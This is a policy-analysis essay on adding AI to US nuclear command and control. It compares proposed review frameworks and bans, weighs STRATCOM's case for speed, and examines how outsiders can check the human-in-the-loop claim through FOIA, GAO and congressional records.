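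In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that every nuclear-armed country needs new reviews that account for AI. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment stays central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. The article argues that all three assumptions may fail with AI. It also warns that AI can influence a nuclear decision from outside the command system, through intelligence analysis, cyber operations or targeting.

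The point about testing is persuasive, as the imaginary filter shows, but the first assumption was doubtful long before AI. A 46-cent chip and a badly seated circuit card made nuclear systems behave in ways their designers had not intended. The proposal is useful more for its breadth, since a review could cover the general-purpose AI tool that an analyst uses to write a briefing, which no weapon certification would. NC3 alone has more than 200 systems, so reviewers would have to be selective. They could start with software that removes information before a person sees it.

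### Does the government have guidance yet?

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* stated that there was no government guidance to manage or limit the use of AI in NC3. The finding came from a one-day unclassified workshop with 30 participants, some of them from the government. It was too sweeping even then, because the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop and Congress's statement of policy in section 1638 already existed.

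A narrower version of the finding is more convincing, namely that participants knew of no agreed way to assess a proposal to add AI or to compare it with something simpler. A promise about human control does not give engineers a maximum acceptable number of missed launches.

Judging by public documents, the narrower finding still seems to hold. The surety instruction of December 2024 requires assessments of threats from "emerging and disruptive technology", but neither it nor the Air Force's January 2026 directive mentions AI. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held a larger meeting, with more than 60 participants. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), concluded that testing was lagging behind the development of new uses and proposed a special testing system for nuclear-related AI. President Trump ordered an update to the autonomous weapons policy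 in June, but that policy covers only weapons, so the update does not fill this gap. As late as September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that the necessary safety and security frameworks were not under way. Classified guidance could exist, but officials have not pointed to any in response to these complaints.

The 2025 workshop's report describes AI as already present in early warning, but its example is "classic AI", which follows programmed rules and combines data from several command centers. This is the same fixed-rule automation that the older documents describe. The report adds that the United States is probably exploring machine learning too.

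### Two proposals for filling the gap

The Federation of American Scientists has also published *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, which proposes what guidance should contain. An AI policy fellow wrote it while Cotton led STRATCOM. The framework would test how often AI systems confidently state false information, how much operators over-rely on them, and how well they withstand attack. Testers would watch operators at work when they were tired, distracted or under pressure, which few laboratory experiments do.

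In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the Arms Control Association's director proposes limits that would apply however well a system performs (Kimball, 2026). AI used for warning would have to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and AI-assisted software could not choose targets for the war plan or during a nuclear conflict.

| | Federation's framework | Kimball's proposals |
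|---|---|---|
| Main method | Test each system before using it | Forbid certain connections and uses |
| Who would apply it | STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office | Governments, by law or agreement |
| Outside check | Two AI-related offices would join the Nuclear Weapons Council | Regular reports to international experts, and independent audits |
| Result for the imaginary filter | Depends on its test results | Allowed if disconnected from launch authority |

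Physical disconnection is easy to inspect and does not depend on anyone's test scores. However, it does not protect against a false warning from the warning filter, which can do harm by convincing the President even if no wire connects the filter to a missile. The ban on choosing targets would have more effect, since STRATCOM's planners already use software to develop attack options.

The federation's framework is aimed at the harder problem but has its own weaknesses. STRATCOM would help write the tests, help apply them and then use the systems that passed. The Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal for the Defense and Energy departments, would gain expertise in AI but still consist of government officials. The independent audits Kimball calls for would improve on that if the auditors had clearances and could see failed tests. The framework's first category also suits a chatbot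 better than a filter, because a filter fails by missing things rather than making them up. The list from the 2026 meeting fits better. It includes false alarms, deliberate deception, the performance of operators and software together, and "model drift", a decline in accuracy as the world changes after training.

The federation's publications differ on how risky AI in early warning is. The 2025 workshop report lists warning among the "low-stakes" uses, while the proposed framework describes the stakes as significantly higher than in modeling old warheads. The framework is right, given the effects of false warnings in 1979 and 1980. The workshop's participants may have been thinking of fixed-rule programs, but a failure of conventional equipment caused the false warnings of June 1980.

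Under either approach, it would help to adopt a safeguard from the Federation of American Scientists that requires new testing and authorization before the military uses a tool introduced for a minor job in a more sensitive one. Without that rule, someone could change a setting and turn a filter approved for highlighting into one that deletes. The Arms Control Association promises more specific options from *Firebreaks*, its project with two partner organizations.

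### The case for moving faster

STRATCOM's commanders think waiting is the greater danger. Cotton said in October 2024 that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture" and could help combine nuclear and conventional operations. In his 2025 statement to the Senate, he saw a chance to close the gap "toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Correll told the House in March 2026 that AI now helped his command interpret "vast data streams". The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" military.

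A good argument supports these statements. Hundreds of new satellites will produce more data than crews can sort, so some kind of filter has to discard most of it. If officials reject a learned filter, a cruder rule may take its place and miss more. Slow approval also keeps old software in service, with flaws that nobody has time to fix.

But this is a reason to fund faster and better testing, not to test less. Cotton himself said in 2024 that researchers should map the unexpected behavior and chains of failure that AI might bring. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop pointed out that other measures, including changes in doctrine, could also give a President more time, and that nobody had compared them with AI. One panelist at the 2026 meeting saw value in delay, because diplomacy works at human speed and a slower response can keep a crisis from growing.

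### What an outsider can check

Much of what the public knows about STRATCOM's procedures comes from records released under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them except for portions the law allows it to withhold, such as classified information.

Outside checking is slow, and some of the delay comes after STRATCOM releases a document. Hayes recounts that the Nautilus Institute requested several STRATCOM documents in October 2018 to prepare for a 2019 conference. STRATCOM sent Instruction 526-01, on weapon testing, in November 2020, after the conference. The instruction was then only five months old, newer than the request, but Hayes's analysis came out more than five years later, in March 2026. The missile warning instruction was already about seven years old when the institute received it.

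STRATCOM's reply also corrected a mistake in the testing instruction, a confusion between a system's design life and its operational life. Disclosure had this small benefit because someone had to reread the text before releasing it.

STRATCOM withheld some unclassified parts of the instruction under the "mosaic" theory, which holds that individually harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined. For example, one page might give the number of test flights a year, and another the smallest decline in reliability that those flights could detect. Together they could help a reader estimate how confident planners are in a missile. The theory is sound in principle, but it is very hard to challenge because a requester cannot see the other pieces, and if applied broadly it could justify withholding almost any number.

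The redactions removed the most useful figures, such as how large a decline in reliability should cause concern. Outsiders can therefore learn how STRATCOM defines reliability, but not how reliable it thinks its forces are.

The *United States Strategic Command Reading Room*, the command's online library, is sparse. In September 2025, it did not list the testing instruction that STRATCOM had released almost five years earlier, so someone who relied on the page would not know the instruction was available. The newest posting at that time dated from August 2019.

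Four other sources fill some of the gaps, and each has a different weakness.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) comes closest to an outside inspector, because its auditors can compare agencies' records with what officials claim. Its reports from the 1980s are still among the best evidence on NORAD's false alarms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a more recent GAO finding that nearly all the weapons the Pentagon was developing had "mission critical cyber vulnerabilities". This finding covers weapons in general, so it is a reason to test new warning software thoroughly, but it doesn't prove that the software has the same flaws.

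The Congressional Research Service explains what the law requires and who is responsible for each task. It works mostly from other people's documents and does not test equipment. Its reports are most useful for catching an official who claims that a policy is a law.

The Pentagon's testers have the access that GAO's auditors might lack during an exercise, and the surety instruction requires the testers to report independently. But a detailed account of how a command system failed would help an attacker, so the public is unlikely to see the most important results.

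Congressional hearings put commanders on the record. Hyten admitted in a hearing that he could not explain why his system worked so well, and the figure of 410 aging risks in the Minuteman force also came from a hearing. However, the witnesses run the systems they describe and choose which figures to present. Congress may also receive annual reports on surety, which include the services' assessments of risks from new technology. A member could ask in a hearing what warning data the software discards without review, and receive the detailed answer in private.

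### Tracing one claim

In his 2025 statement, as Hays quotes it, Cotton promised a human in the loop "in all cases" and for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start and end nuclear use. When the government repeated "in all cases" in May 2026, it dropped the phrase about critical actions. The table compares the claim with the public evidence for each step.

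| Step | Evidence | Date | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicate warning data | STRATCOM's warning instruction | 2011 | Software did this with nobody in the loop |
| Releasing a theater warning | STRATCOM's warning instruction | 2011 | An operator had to act |
| Releasing a strategic warning | Changes after the June 1980 alarms | Early 1980s | NORAD's commander had to release it |
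| Assessing an attack | Pentagon handbook and NORAD testimony | 2020 and 2026 | NORAD's commander makes the judgment |
| Preparing options | Air Force budget documents | Fiscal 2026 | Planners use software, but the division of work is unclear |
| Choosing to use a weapon | Surety instruction | 2024 | Only the President may decide |
| Sending the order | Knight-Boyle's account | 2025 | Staff prepare the message and a network relays it |
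| Launching | Pentagon handbook and Air Force rules | 2013 to 2020 | Crews must act together and need outside codes |
| Ending nuclear use | Treaty report | 2026 | A promise, with no description of the procedure |

The evidence about launching is strongest because it includes locks, codes and rules about who must be present, not just statements of intent. The evidence about strategic warning is old, and STRATCOM's 2011 instruction does not make clear whether a person released every notification.

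The first row is the hardest to reconcile with the official claim, because the program deleted messages without approval and the claim, taken literally, covers "all cases". An official could reply that removing a duplicate is not critical, or that a person later reviews the warning as a whole. Either answer might be reasonable for a simple rule, but not for a learned filter that discarded faint signals, because the person reviewing the warning would not know what was missing. STRATCOM could make its claim much easier to check, without revealing any sensor's limits, by listing the steps at which software discards, ranks or forwards information without a person's approval.
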